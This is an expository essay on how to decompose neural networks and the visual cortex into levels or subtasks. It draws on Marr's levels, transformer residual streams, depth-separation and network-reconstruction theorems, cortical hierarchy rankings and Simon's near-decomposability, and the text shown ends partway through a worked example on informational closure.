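# How to decompose a neural network or other processing system into levels or subtasks, and what justifies one decomposition over another

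## What it means to break a processing system into levels or subtasks

A processing system turns inputs into outputs. A cash register turns prices into a total, and a language model turns text into a guess about the next word. People who study such systems usually want to know more than which input produces which output, so they describe the system as a set of parts, each with a job, that together produce its behaviour. This description is called a decomposition. Some decompositions put the parts in an order, and each position in that order is a level. For example, a textbook might describe vision as proceeding from edges to shapes to objects. Other decompositions name subtasks, which are smaller problems the system solves on the way to its output.

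Several decompositions usually fit all the available observations. Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to infer mental stages from reaction times, neuroscientists faced it in the visual cortex, and researchers now face it with artificial neural networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of these networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the people who build a network specify how it learns but not what it learns. Its subtasks are therefore not specified in advance, and anyone who wants to know them has to reconstruct them.

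### Two programs, one function

Take two small programs that each accept three numbers, a, b and c.

```
Program 1:   s = a + b
             output = s · c

Program 2:   p = a · c
             q = b · c
             output = p + q
```

The two programs give the same output for every choice of numbers because of the distributive law. With a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, both give 20, but Program 1 computes 5 as an intermediate value, while Program 2 computes 8 and 12. As long as the arithmetic is exact, we can't tell the programs apart from their inputs and outputs alone. Even the number of steps depends on the machine, since Program 2 takes three steps on a machine that does one operation at a time and two on a machine that can do both multiplications at once.

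Looking inside the programs helps tell them apart. Setting s to zero in Program 1 makes the output 0, while setting p to zero in Program 2 still leaves an output of 12, because the other product remains. Reading values without changing them gives weaker evidence. Someone who knows p, q and c in Program 2 can work out a + b by dividing p + q by c (when c is not zero), although the program never computes that sum. Probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property off a network's internal numbers, has the same limitation. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

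When arithmetic is inexact, the difference between the two programs can show up in their outputs. Suppose the machine rounds every result to two significant figures, and let a = 13, b = 14 and c = 11. The exact answer is 297. Program 1 gives 300, while Program 2 rounds 143 to 140 and 154 to 150, then adds them to give 290.

### Four things people call levels

The word "level" can refer to several different orderings. Craver's *Levels* (2015), a philosophical study of the word, recommends asking, for each use, what items are being sorted, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items at the same level. Four uses matter for decomposition.

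A layer is one block of a network's architecture. The designer sets the number of layers, which anyone can count in the code. How this number relates to the computation is an open question, since a network with forty layers might do a given task in three steps, with the remaining layers contributing nothing useful to it.

Stages order the work from upstream to downstream. In Craver's example, the early visual system, signals pass from the retina through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus to the primary visual cortex. He notes that this ignores feedback. When signals also run backwards, a stage nearer the input doesn't always act earlier. Unlike a layer, a stage in a neural network is a hypothesis that a run of consecutive layers does one kind of work.

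Levels of description come from the vision scientist David Marr, who explained them with a supermarket cash register (Marr, 1982). The level of computation covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The level of algorithm and representation covers how the machine adds, for instance with decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying. The level of implementation covers the physical device that carries out the steps. A child with a pencil and a register full of transistors may follow the same algorithm. Devices can also be built from unusual materials, such as the tic-tac-toe player that two engineers made from Tinkertoys, a wooden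 construction set.

Craver stresses that Marr's three levels all describe the same whole system, rather than successive steps in its processing. Programs 1 and 2 share a computation but differ in algorithm. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to language models. The claim that a model completes sentences grammatically is about computation. The claim that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb is about the algorithm. The claim that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number is about implementation. Most disputes over subtasks concern claims about the algorithm, while most measurements concern claims about implementation.

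The number of levels of description is unsettled. Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, counted four, including a separate level at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. Marr's book has three. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, splits Marr's implementation level into intrinsic causal structure, the functions of an organism, and the organism's coupling to its environment, which makes five. These counts reflect the distinctions their authors needed, not measurements. McClamrock, in *Marr's Three Levels*, calls the three-level analysis promising but misleading.

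Finally, levels can be related by composition, as when molecules make up synapses and synapses join cells into circuits. Craver thinks that such levels are real but local. His only rule for being at the same level is that neither thing is a part of the other. Most things in the world meet that condition, so "same level" means little outside one particular whole. Eronen goes further in *Levels of Organization* and argues that the simpler notions of scale and composition can serve every purpose for which people want levels of this kind.

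Mixing these senses of "level" causes confusion. For example, a neuron in the last layer of a network can correctly be called "low-level" because it is a small part of the network, or "high-level" because it comes late in the processing.

### What a neural network is made of

An artificial neuron takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function, such as one that stays small until the total crosses a threshold and then climbs. The network's weights store what it has learned. Training adjusts them little by little to bring the network's outputs closer to the ones its trainers want. In the simplest networks, a layer is a row of neurons that all take their inputs from the row before.

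NETtalk was a neural network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds in the 1980s. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) describes a version with three layers, 309 neurons and 18,629 weights. The middle layer had 80 neurons, and a typical pairing of a letter with a sound strongly activated about 15 of them. Training from different random starting weights produced different networks, but in every network the researchers analysed, the activation patterns for vowels clustered together, away from those for consonants. A description in terms of vowels and consonants therefore applied across networks whose individual weights did not match. This does not establish that NETtalk solved "vowel or consonant?" as a subtask, because, as Program 2 illustrates, a system may not act on a distinction that an observer can find in it.

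A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training.

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer of a standard transformer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Neither replaces the list it receives. Each adds its output to it. If h is the list going into a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling operation,

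```
m     = h + Attention(h)
h_new = m + MLP(m)
```

and the list at the end is the token's starting numbers plus everything that every attention module and MLP has added along the way. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. It has a consequence for anyone who wants to divide a transformer into stages: what layer 3 adds is still in the sum when the computation reaches layer 20, unless something in between has cancelled it. Layers far apart in the diagram can work together directly, and neighbours can have nothing to do with each other.

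The parts of a decomposition can be directions in the space of activations rather than single neurons. For example, the activations of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis per neuron. If the network encodes a quantity along the diagonal, both neurons are needed to track it. Several such directions together span a subspace. Barez and colleagues explain that the neuron axes are special inside an MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but that the residual stream has no special axes, so a meaningful direction there can point anywhere. They also report that single neurons often respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. An analyst proposing parts may therefore choose from infinitely many directions rather than a finite list of neurons.

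Researchers call a subset of a network's parts and connections a circuit when they claim that it produces a behaviour. They often test such a claim by ablation, which means removing a part, or overwriting its output with zero or with its average over many inputs, and seeing what changes. Setting s or p to zero above was an ablation.

A language model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token, and KL divergence is a common way to measure how much that set changes. It takes the logarithm of each token's original probability divided by its new one, weights the result by the original probability, and adds up the results over all possible tokens. Suppose a model gives "blue" 0.9 and "grey" 0.1, and after an ablation gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two sets are identical. Swapping the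 original and new probabilities gives about 0.51, so the order matters. KL divergence also detects damage that a count of right answers would miss, such as "blue" falling from 0.9 to 0.6 while remaining the top guess.

### Three questions about any decomposition

One question is whether a boundary is in the system or whether the observer drew it. Craver contrasts Camillo Golgi, who stained nerve cells with silver nitrate and would have listed their visible structures as the parts, with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who studied electrical signals and would have listed membranes, conductances and voltage gradients. Both lists are good, and each scientist's choice depended on what he wanted to explain, but the parts he listed had to exist in the cell. Churchland and Sejnowski accordingly treat the number of levels of organisation in the nervous system as something for experiments to settle.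 Some systems may have no intermediate levels. In a regular network of simple, identical nodes, for example, there may be nothing worth naming between the node and the whole.

If only a system's inputs and outputs are known, an unlimited number of decompositions fit the data, since one can always add a step that doubles a number and a later one that halves it. A more useful question is how many remain after ruling out unnecessary steps and adding measurements and interventions from inside the system. If exactly one remains, the explanation is identifiable relative to those criteria and data, but this is not guaranteed.

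If several decompositions remain, experiments can help researchers choose among them. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, a step in seeing depth. Both algorithms were based on the same theory of the computation. Experiments on human perception ruled out the first as the brain's method and best supported something roughly like the second. Marr's general point was that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways near the limits of their performance, as the two arithmetic programs do under rounding. In an artificial network, researchers can also change the internal computation directly, for instance by replacing an internal value with the one the network computes on another input (an interchange intervention). Some philosophers doubt that only one decomposition can be right and hold that several can be right for different purposes,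 a position called explanatory pluralism.

### Why a plausible story is weak evidence

People often accept a decomposition because it makes sense to them. This is a poor test, because people can easily find a sensible explanation for any part they have picked out. Analysts choose the part first, often because it showed a striking pattern, and label it afterwards. If a pattern appears by accident in one neuron out of a thousand, an analyst searching 10,000 neurons will find about ten that look like discoveries.

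Support for this worry comes mainly from individual cases, including one from Marr's own work. Edwin Land and John McCann had proposed that the visual system separates the colour of surfaces from changes in lighting by filtering out gradual variation. Berthold Horn found a parallel algorithm for doing this, and Marr suggested how neurons in the retina could run it. The account clearly defined a problem, gave a working method for solving it and identified neurons that might carry it out, but Marr later wrote, "I do not now believe that this is at all a correct analysis".

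A microprocessor is a clearer case because engineers know how it works. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording ran three video games on one in 2017 and applied the standard tools of neuroscience. Tuning curves, which plot how strongly a part responds as some property varies, showed selectivity that looked just like the selectivity of cells recorded in sensory cortex. An analyst could have assigned a meaning to each curve without understanding any better how the chip computes. *Representation biases* (2025) cites this work among cases where neuroscience methods gave unexpected results on systems that people already understood. It also cites a related warning that two systems with similar internal patterns may not perform similar computations.

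Research on language models has the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues note that many of the features current methods extract from a network's activations may be illusory or play no causal part in its behaviour. A causal test can show that a feature affects behaviour, but it does not rule out rival decompositions. Their example is a direction in the residual stream that researchers can use to make a model more or less likely to refuse requests. Although the direction has a sensible label and a demonstrable effect, the model may also represent refusal in other ways, across other layers, that nobody has found.

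## How the same data can fit different numbers of layers

Someone who sees only a network's inputs and outputs has to infer how many layers it has, and many numbers usually fit the data. Neuroscientists have no code to consult, so they have to infer the brain's levels from measurements of its wiring. Below, "level" refers either to a layer of an artificial network's architecture or to a visual cortical area's place in a ranking based on anatomy.

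### Adding layers without changing the function

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 6. Two layers that multiply by 2 and then by 3 do the same job. When the input is a list of numbers, a matrix of weights W takes the place of the 6, and for any invertible matrix M,

```
W x = (W M⁻¹)(M x)
```

M might rotate the list, so that the values between the two layers look nothing like the input. The next layer then undoes the rotation as it computes the output. An analyst who found the rotated values could correctly list "rotate" as one of this network's subtasks, even though the function doesn't require it.

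Anyone who has the weights can spot this trick by multiplying the two matrices back together. Nonlinear layers do not collapse so easily. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Two ReLU units can carry any number through a layer unchanged:

```
x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
```

Two units can pass on a number x without changing it. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. If x is 3, the units hold 3 and 0, and the difference is 3. If x is −3, they hold 0 and 3, and the difference is −3. An engineer could delete a layer built from such pairs, connect its neighbours directly and get the same output. Setting all the layer's units to zero would still disrupt every later layer. The damage from this ablation shows that signals pass through the layer,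 but not that the layer computes anything.

An extra layer is even easier to add to a network with a residual stream. A block whose final weights are all zero adds nothing to the stream, so ablating it has no effect. Exact zeros are unlikely in a trained network, but a transformer with more layers than a task requires can spread a known computation over the spare ones, which also makes it harder to tell how many layers the computation needs.

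Every network therefore has arbitrarily deep equivalents with identical outputs. Behaviour alone can't set an upper bound on the number of layers, but it can set a lower bound if something limits the network's size.

### What a shallow network costs

The standard example is the tent map, a function of one number between 0 and 1. It climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, builds it from ReLU units. Between 0 and 1, two of them are enough:

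```
m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)
```

Up to ½, only the first term is active, so the slope is 2. Beyond ½, the other term subtracts 4 from the slope, making it −2.

The output also lies between 0 and 1, so it can be the input to another copy of the same two units. As x rises from 0 to ½, m(x) rises from 0 to 1, and the next copy's output traces a complete tent. As x rises from ½ to 1, m(x) falls back to 0, and the next copy's output traces a second tent. Each further copy doubles the number of tents. With ten copies, the network has 20 units in 10 layers, and its graph is a zigzag of 512 tents, or 1,024 straight pieces.

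A network with a single hidden layer has one row of units between input and output. Each unit can add at most one corner to the graph, at the input where it switches on or off. A zigzag of 1,024 pieces has 1,023 corners, so this network needs at least 1,023 units. With 1,024 units, one for the initial slope and one for each corner, it can match the zigzag exactly. Matus Telgarsky gave the general rule in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015). Adding a function with k pieces to one with l pieces gives at most k + l pieces, whereas feeding one into the other can give k times l.

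Some networks between these extremes also compute the zigzag. Two tents in succession make a function with four pieces, which a single layer of four units can compute, so five such layers reproduce the whole zigzag. Five tents in succession make 32 pieces, so two layers of 32 units also reproduce it.

| Hidden layers | Units in each layer | Units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
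| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The ten-layer and five-layer networks have the same number of units and produce identical outputs, so an analyst who prefers the smallest network that fits the data has no reason to choose one over the other. Psychologists face a similar problem when serial and parallel models of a mental process predict the same reaction times.

These counts are for an exact match, and a shallow network might still approximate the function well. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, ruled this out for some functions. For every whole number k, he constructed a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate well. Their outputs differ by at least 1/64 on average over the inputs. With k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and the theorem rules out every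 network with up to 20 layers and about a million units. The guarantee is much weaker with k = 10, where the deep network has 3,012 units and the theorem rules out only networks with up to 10 layers and 1,024 units.

Telgarsky's proof counts how often a function swings up and down. A function with few swings must miss many of the swings of a function with many. Telgarsky bounds the number of swings a network can produce. The number of layers appears in the exponent of this bound and the number of units only in the base, so a network with few layers needs an enormous number of units to produce as many swings as a deeper one. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, compares the result to older theorems about logic circuits, in which shallow circuits must grow exponentially to imitate certain deeper ones. The survey also points out that Telgarsky's function depends on only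 one of its input coordinates, so the difficulty does not come from complicated, high-dimensional data.

The results above measure a network's size by counting its units. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) instead uses the magnitude of the weights, and the advantage of depth disappears. By this measure, any network for the ten-tent zigzag has a size of at least 1,023 × 1,024, or 1,047,552, whatever its number of layers. Each tent doubles the slope of the graph, so ten tents make it 1,024 times as steep, and the weights have to produce that steepness however they are arranged. The claim that a function needs many layers therefore assumes a limit on the network's size, and somebody has to choose how to measure that size.

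The zigzag is also an artificial case, chosen because it is hard for shallow networks. It shows that a minimum depth can exist for a network of a given size, but it gives no estimate of the minimum depth needed to translate a sentence or recognise a face.

### When outputs reveal the layers

Given how easy it is to add layers, it may come as a surprise that for some families of networks the outputs determine the number of layers exactly. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved this for networks of tanh units. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketch the argument and list the conditions:

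- The network is a plain stack of layers, with tanh at every unit, including the output.
- The observer knows the output perfectly for every possible input.
- No weight is zero.
- Each unit adds a constant to its total before applying tanh. None of these constants is zero, and no two in the same layer have the same absolute value.
- When one unit feeds two units in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction with a small denominator. (How small depends on the width of the layer.)

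Weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy the last three conditions with probability one. If two networks meet all the conditions and have the same outputs, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer and the same weights, except that the units within a hidden layer may be in a different order and the sign of everything going into and out of a hidden unit may be flipped.

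The proof extends the input from real numbers to complex ones. Tanh is smooth on the real numbers but goes to infinity at certain complex numbers, called poles. The poles of a first-layer unit are equally spaced along a line. Near each pole, the unit sends huge values to the next layer, and these values include infinitely many poles of tanh. The poles of each second-layer unit therefore cluster around those of the first layer, the poles of each third-layer unit cluster around those of the second, and so on.

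To count the layers, one takes all the singularities of the output, keeps only those with others arbitrarily close to them, and repeats until none remain. The number of rounds is the number of layers. The way the singularities cluster also gives the layers' widths. In an example that Fefferman and Markel draw, three spiral arms of poles converge on each of the most complicated singularities, so the last hidden layer has three units.

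Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, found a sign of layer order that does not require complex numbers. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces joined at creases, which can appear wherever a unit switches between off and on. The inputs where a unit switches form its boundary.

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can have two first-layer units that compute a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1). The boundary of unit a is the straight line x₁ = 0. The boundary of the second-layer unit is where a + b = 1. When both inputs are positive, this is the slanting line x₁ + x₂ = 1. When x₁ is negative, a is zero, so the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. The second-layer boundary therefore bends where it meets the boundary of a. In a wider network, other units would keep the crease along a's boundary visible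 on both sides of the crossing, so an observer would see that boundary run straight through.

Rolnick and Körding proved that this holds in general. Where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the unit in the deeper layer, and if neither bends, the units share a layer. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two units. Their algorithm searches along random lines through input space for points where the slope of the output changes. At each point, it finds the local direction of the boundary, then checks distant points to see whether the boundary is still straight. Straight boundaries belong to the first layer. The algorithm then follows the bent ones to their crossings with boundaries it has already identified, working through the network layer by layer.

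The theorem about order covers networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, except for choices of weights that have zero probability. It also requires every switch to leave a crease in the output. Recovering the weights further requires the boundaries of each pair of connected units to cross somewhere, which doesn't happen in many ordinary networks. For example, if one unit is always off when the other is on, their boundaries never meet. Small changes to the weight between them then have no effect on the output, so that weight can't be recovered from outputs. Rolnick and Körding show that random weights have a real chance of producing networks with extra ambiguities of this kind.

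The experiments used small networks, some with random weights and others trained to recognise handwritten digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. The algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers. It also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks, though it sometimes missed a small fraction of that layer's weights. The theorem has no limit on depth, but the experiments did not go beyond these cases.

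These theorems can hold even though adding a useless layer is easy, because their conditions exclude such layers. Fefferman's family excludes purely linear layers, and a block of zeros breaks the rule that no weight is zero. The pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) switches at x = 0 without leaving a crease, which breaks Rolnick and Körding's condition. Their theorem also doesn't settle the choice between the two 20-unit networks for the zigzag, because when the input is a single number, a boundary is only a set of points and cannot bend.

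So an analyst can determine the architecture from the outputs only if they already know what kind of network produced them and that it has no idle layers. That may be a fair assumption for a network of a known type, but with an unfamiliar system, it is part of what the analyst wanted to find out. Neither theorem fits language models well. Rolnick and Körding expect their method to extend, with modifications, to networks with a residual stream, but the method depends on the network computing a function made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and attention does not produce such a function.

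### Small errors reopen the question

Both theorems concern exact outputs. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that a designer could defeat their algorithm by adding noise to the output. The trouble goes deeper than one algorithm, however, because a small tolerance is enough to hide a whole layer. For small δ,

```
tanh(δx)/δ ≈ x − δ²x³/3
```

With δ = 0.05 and x between −1 and 1, tanh(δx)/δ differs from x by less than 0.001. A designer could therefore add a tanh layer that first divides every number by 20, and have the next layer multiply by 20, which changes only that layer's weights. An analyst who accepts errors of one part in a thousand in these values would not notice the added layer. With a smaller δ, a stricter analyst would not notice it either.

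Fefferman's theorem does not cover this layer, because some of its weights are zero. Replacing the zeros with sufficiently tiny numbers, and slightly adjusting any other weights that break the theorem's conditions, makes the theorem apply and barely changes the output. This gives two networks, one a layer deeper than the other, and the theorem correctly implies that their outputs differ, but on ordinary inputs the difference is tiny. The poles that would reveal the extra layer are far from those inputs. In terms of the value entering that layer, the nearest poles lie about 31 units from zero along the imaginary axis, and they move further away as δ shrinks.

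An added layer of ReLU units can leave a network's outputs on the data exactly unchanged. ReLU(x + 100) − 100 equals x whenever x is at least −100, so if the values reaching the layer never fall below −100 in the data, no amount of such data will reveal it. Someone who can choose the inputs might find the bend at −100 by pushing the values far enough, which is one reason Rolnick and Körding's algorithm searches along very long lines.

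Telgarsky's result is much less fragile, because it guarantees an average gap of 1/64 rather than just some difference. Approximate measurements of the output can therefore rule out networks with too few layers for their size, but not networks with too many.

### Ranking the areas of the visual cortex

Anatomists had a similar problem counting the levels of the visual system. In 1991, Felleman and Van Essen's *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* gathered the published evidence on 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex and 305 connections between them. They wanted to know whether the areas form a hierarchy and, if so, how many levels it has.

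Their evidence came from the thickness of the cortex, which is a sheet of tissue with six layers of cells. (These have nothing in common with the layers of an artificial network except the name.) By injecting tracers, anatomists can see in which cortical layers a connection starts and ends. Felleman and Van Essen used this to decide which way the connection runs:

| Direction of the connection | Where its cells lie | Where it ends |
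|---|---|---|
| Ascending | Over 70% in the upper layers, or a mixture | Mostly in layer 4 |
| Lateral | A mixture | Evenly across the layers |
| Descending | Over 70% in the deep layers, or a mixture | Mostly outside layer 4 |

An area must be above every area that sends it ascending connections and below every area that sends it descending ones. Lateral connections join areas on the same level. Counting up from the primary visual cortex (V1), Felleman and Van Essen got ten levels of cortex. Adding the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus below these, and two memory-related regions above, brought the total to fourteen. Earlier versions had six levels for 13 areas and seven for 17, so the number of levels had grown with the data.

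The rules left a good deal to judgement. Anatomists had originally held that ascending connections always start in the upper layers. When some turned out to start in a mixture of layers and still end in layer 4, Felleman and Van Essen changed the rule so that a mixed origin was compatible with any direction. This kept the hierarchy consistent but made the test easier to pass. When the evidence allowed an area to go on several levels, they generally chose the lowest, but they placed two areas, MIP and MDP, on the fifth level even though any lower one would also have fit the evidence.

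Even so, three relationships contradicted the final ranking, and every attempt to fix them by moving areas created more contradictions. By a broader count, 33 links were irregular in some way. Felleman and Van Essen suggested that the cortex might be only roughly hierarchical, or that it might be perfectly hierarchical and the measurements noisy. They did not think the data were enough to tell which was true.

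An area's level is also not the number of processing steps between it and the visual input. V1 sends connections directly to areas on each of the next four levels, and a signal could in principle cross the entire cortical ranking with a single relay, so a ranking by shortest route would look quite different. *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks* reports that audiences who see the famous diagram without an explanation often assume that it sorts areas by number of steps.

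The rules do not determine the number of levels. Suppose area A sends ascending connections to B and C, both of these send ascending connections to D, and nobody knows how B and C are related. There are three levels if B and C share one, and four if either is above the other. All three rankings obey every rule. Each further area with gaps in its evidence multiplies the number of possible rankings.

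In *Indeterminate organization of the visual system*, Hilgetag, O'Neill and Young (1996) concluded that the organization of the macaque visual system is indeterminate. Published rankings of its areas had already differed. Felleman and Van Essen put area PO two steps lower than one group had in 1990, and area TF several steps higher than another group had in the same year. They traced most of these differences to how each group interpreted the irregular connections.

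The broad order of the areas seems more stable than the number of levels. *Hierarchical ordering with partial pairwise hierarchical relationships* describes a method that starts from a list of which areas are connected, plus the direction of the connections for V1 alone. Those V1 directions make up only 16 of the 315 directional relationships behind the 1991 ranking, or about 5%, yet the method recovered similar levels. So rankings that fit the full evidence about equally well probably differ mostly in details.

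### What graded measurements settled

The 1991 rules discard information by putting a connection with 71% of its cells in the upper layers in the same category as one with 99%. Felleman and Van Essen's own figures suggest that this difference matters, because connections with more lopsided origins tended to cross more levels. Leaving aside lateral connections, those with a mixed origin crossed an average of 1.71 levels, compared with 2.76 for those that started mainly in the upper layers and 2.68 for those that started mainly in the deep layers.

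In 2000, Pascal Barone and colleagues built on this tendency by using the proportion of a connection's cells in the upper layers as an indication of the distance between two areas in the hierarchy. This measure can order areas that the older rules left tied. If 75% of the cells projecting from A to B lie in the upper layers, and 95% of those projecting from A to C do, then C is probably further above A than B is. This eliminates two of the three rankings in the small example.

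Such a measurement gives a position on a continuous scale, which has no particular number of levels. *Hierarchical and nonhierarchical features of the mouse visual cortical network* applied a graded approach to ten areas of the mouse's visual cortex, using the cortical layers in which connections end. The areas formed a hierarchy, but its levels overlapped, and it contained circuits that were not hierarchical. To count the levels, someone would have to choose how large a gap separates one from the next, because the anatomy does not determine this.

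*What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?* cites a later argument by Jay Hegdé and Felleman himself that a hierarchy of connections does not imply a hierarchy of processing. They also considered the anatomical ranking clear only up to areas V4 and MT, in the middle of the system. Recordings from mice partly support a match between the two hierarchies. Cells in higher-ranked areas generally responded to larger patches of the visual field, and the ventral pathway fitted the hierarchy more strictly than the dorsal one.

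Recordings can also suggest that closely related animals have visual hierarchies of different depths. The tree shrew relies heavily on vision and is one of the closest living relatives of primates. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* reports that the animal's higher visual areas respond later and to larger patches of the visual field, as expected in a hierarchy. But area V2, near the bottom, carries the most complete information about objects of any area the researchers studied, and it contains cells that respond strongly to faces. In primates, neuroscientists usually attribute these functions to the inferotemporal cortex, several levels higher. The researchers leave open whether V2 does everything that the inferotemporal cortex does. If it does, the two visual systems perform similar work with different numbers of levels.

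## Weak coupling as the mark of a boundary between levels

Cortical anatomy leaves open where to draw the boundary between levels. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) offered a general rule that places it where parts stop affecting each other strongly. His levels are levels of composition, and he grouped parts by interaction rather than distance. For example, he identified social groups by who deals with whom, not by who lives near whom, and he pointed out that nerve cells and telephone wires carry strong, specific interactions over long distances.

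### Fast inside a group, slow between groups

Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. At first the cubicles' temperatures vary widely. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature.

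Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable. Over a short time, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long time, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961) works out the mathematics by treating such a system as a set of independent subsystems combined with a simpler system that describes how they affect each other.

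A small example makes the two speeds exact. A system hops at random between four states, and each row below gives the chances of its next state:

```
            to 1       to 2       to 3       to 4
from 1    0.5 − ε    0.5 − ε       ε          ε
from 2    0.5 − ε    0.5 − ε       ε          ε
from 3       ε          ε       0.5 − ε    0.5 − ε
from 4       ε          ε       0.5 − ε    0.5 − ε
```

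When ε is small, states 1 and 2 form one group and states 3 and 4 another. With ε = 0.01, a system that starts in state 1 has probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 of being in states 1, 2, 3 and 4 after one step. Starting in state 2 gives the same probabilities, so after one step it makes no difference which of the two states the system started in.

The difference between the groups lasts longer. Let d be the chance of being in the first group minus the chance of being in the second. At every step the system leaves its group with probability 2ε, which gives

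```
d after one step = (1 − 4ε) · d
```

The factor 1 − 4ε is an eigenvalue of the table, a number that multiplies a particular pattern at each step. The other eigenvalues are 1, for the even spread over all four states, which never changes, and 0 twice, for the differences inside the two groups. With ε = 0.01, the factor is 0.96, so the difference between the groups halves in about 17 steps (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5).

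| ε | Chance of leaving the group in one step | Steps for the difference between groups to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 173 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 17 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 50% | The difference vanishes in one step |

The groups fade gradually as ε increases, until at ε = 0.25 all four rows are the same and no groups remain. An analyst who requires a halving time of at least ten steps will count two groups at ε = 0.01 and none at ε = 0.05, but nothing in the table justifies requiring ten steps rather than three.

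Some real systems have a more convincing boundary because their interaction strengths fall into two separate ranges. Simon gives the energy of a typical covalent bond, the kind that holds a molecule together, as 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and that of a hydrogen bond as about 10. In liquid water, any threshold between the two picks out the same molecules, so the exact choice hardly matters. If the strengths were spread evenly from weak to strong, every threshold would give different groups.

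Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, although they are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems. He explained this with two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts. One has to start again whenever he is interrupted, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. Simon estimated that if the chance of interruption is one in a hundred each time a part is added, the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Evolution would likewise reach complex forms sooner through stable intermediate ones. But he admitted that people may fail to notice or understand complex systems without this structure.

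The watchmaker argument gives little reason to expect near-decomposability in a neural network, because training usually adjusts all the weights together instead of joining finished subassemblies. In a transformer, the residual stream is also an obstacle to near-decomposability, since every layer reads from it and adds to it. It resembles consumption in an economy. Simon found that industries are weakly linked to each other, but that consumption has strong links to most of them.

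### When a coarse description is enough

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on how weak the links are. They take a computer program as their model. When a program runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the behaviour of individual electrons in the transistors. The program's variables therefore form a level that can be understood by itself.

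To state this precisely, let X be the detailed state of a system and Z a coarser description computed from it, such as which group the state belongs to. The level described by Z is informationally closed if

```
I(past of X ; future of Z | past of Z) = 0
```

for a future of any length. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much the detailed history improves a prediction of Z's future for someone who already knows Z's own history. In the building, it would measure how much the separate cubicle readings help to forecast the room temperatures.

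In the four-state example, the future depends only on the current state, so we can test closure by checking whether all the states in a group give the same probabilities for the next group.

```
{1,2} / {3,4}:
   from 1 or 2, chance of {1,2} next = (0.5 − ε) + (0.5 − ε) = 1 − 2ε
   from 3 or 4, chance of {1,2} next = ε + ε = 2ε

{1,3} / {2,4}:
   from any state, chance of {1,3} next = (0.5 − ε) + ε = 0.5
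```

The natural grouping, {1,2}/{3,4}, is closed for every ε, even when the boundary has almost disappeared. The odd grouping, {1,3}/{2,4}, is closed too. Its sequence of groups is a series of fair coin tosses, so knowing the exact state doesn't help to predict the next group.

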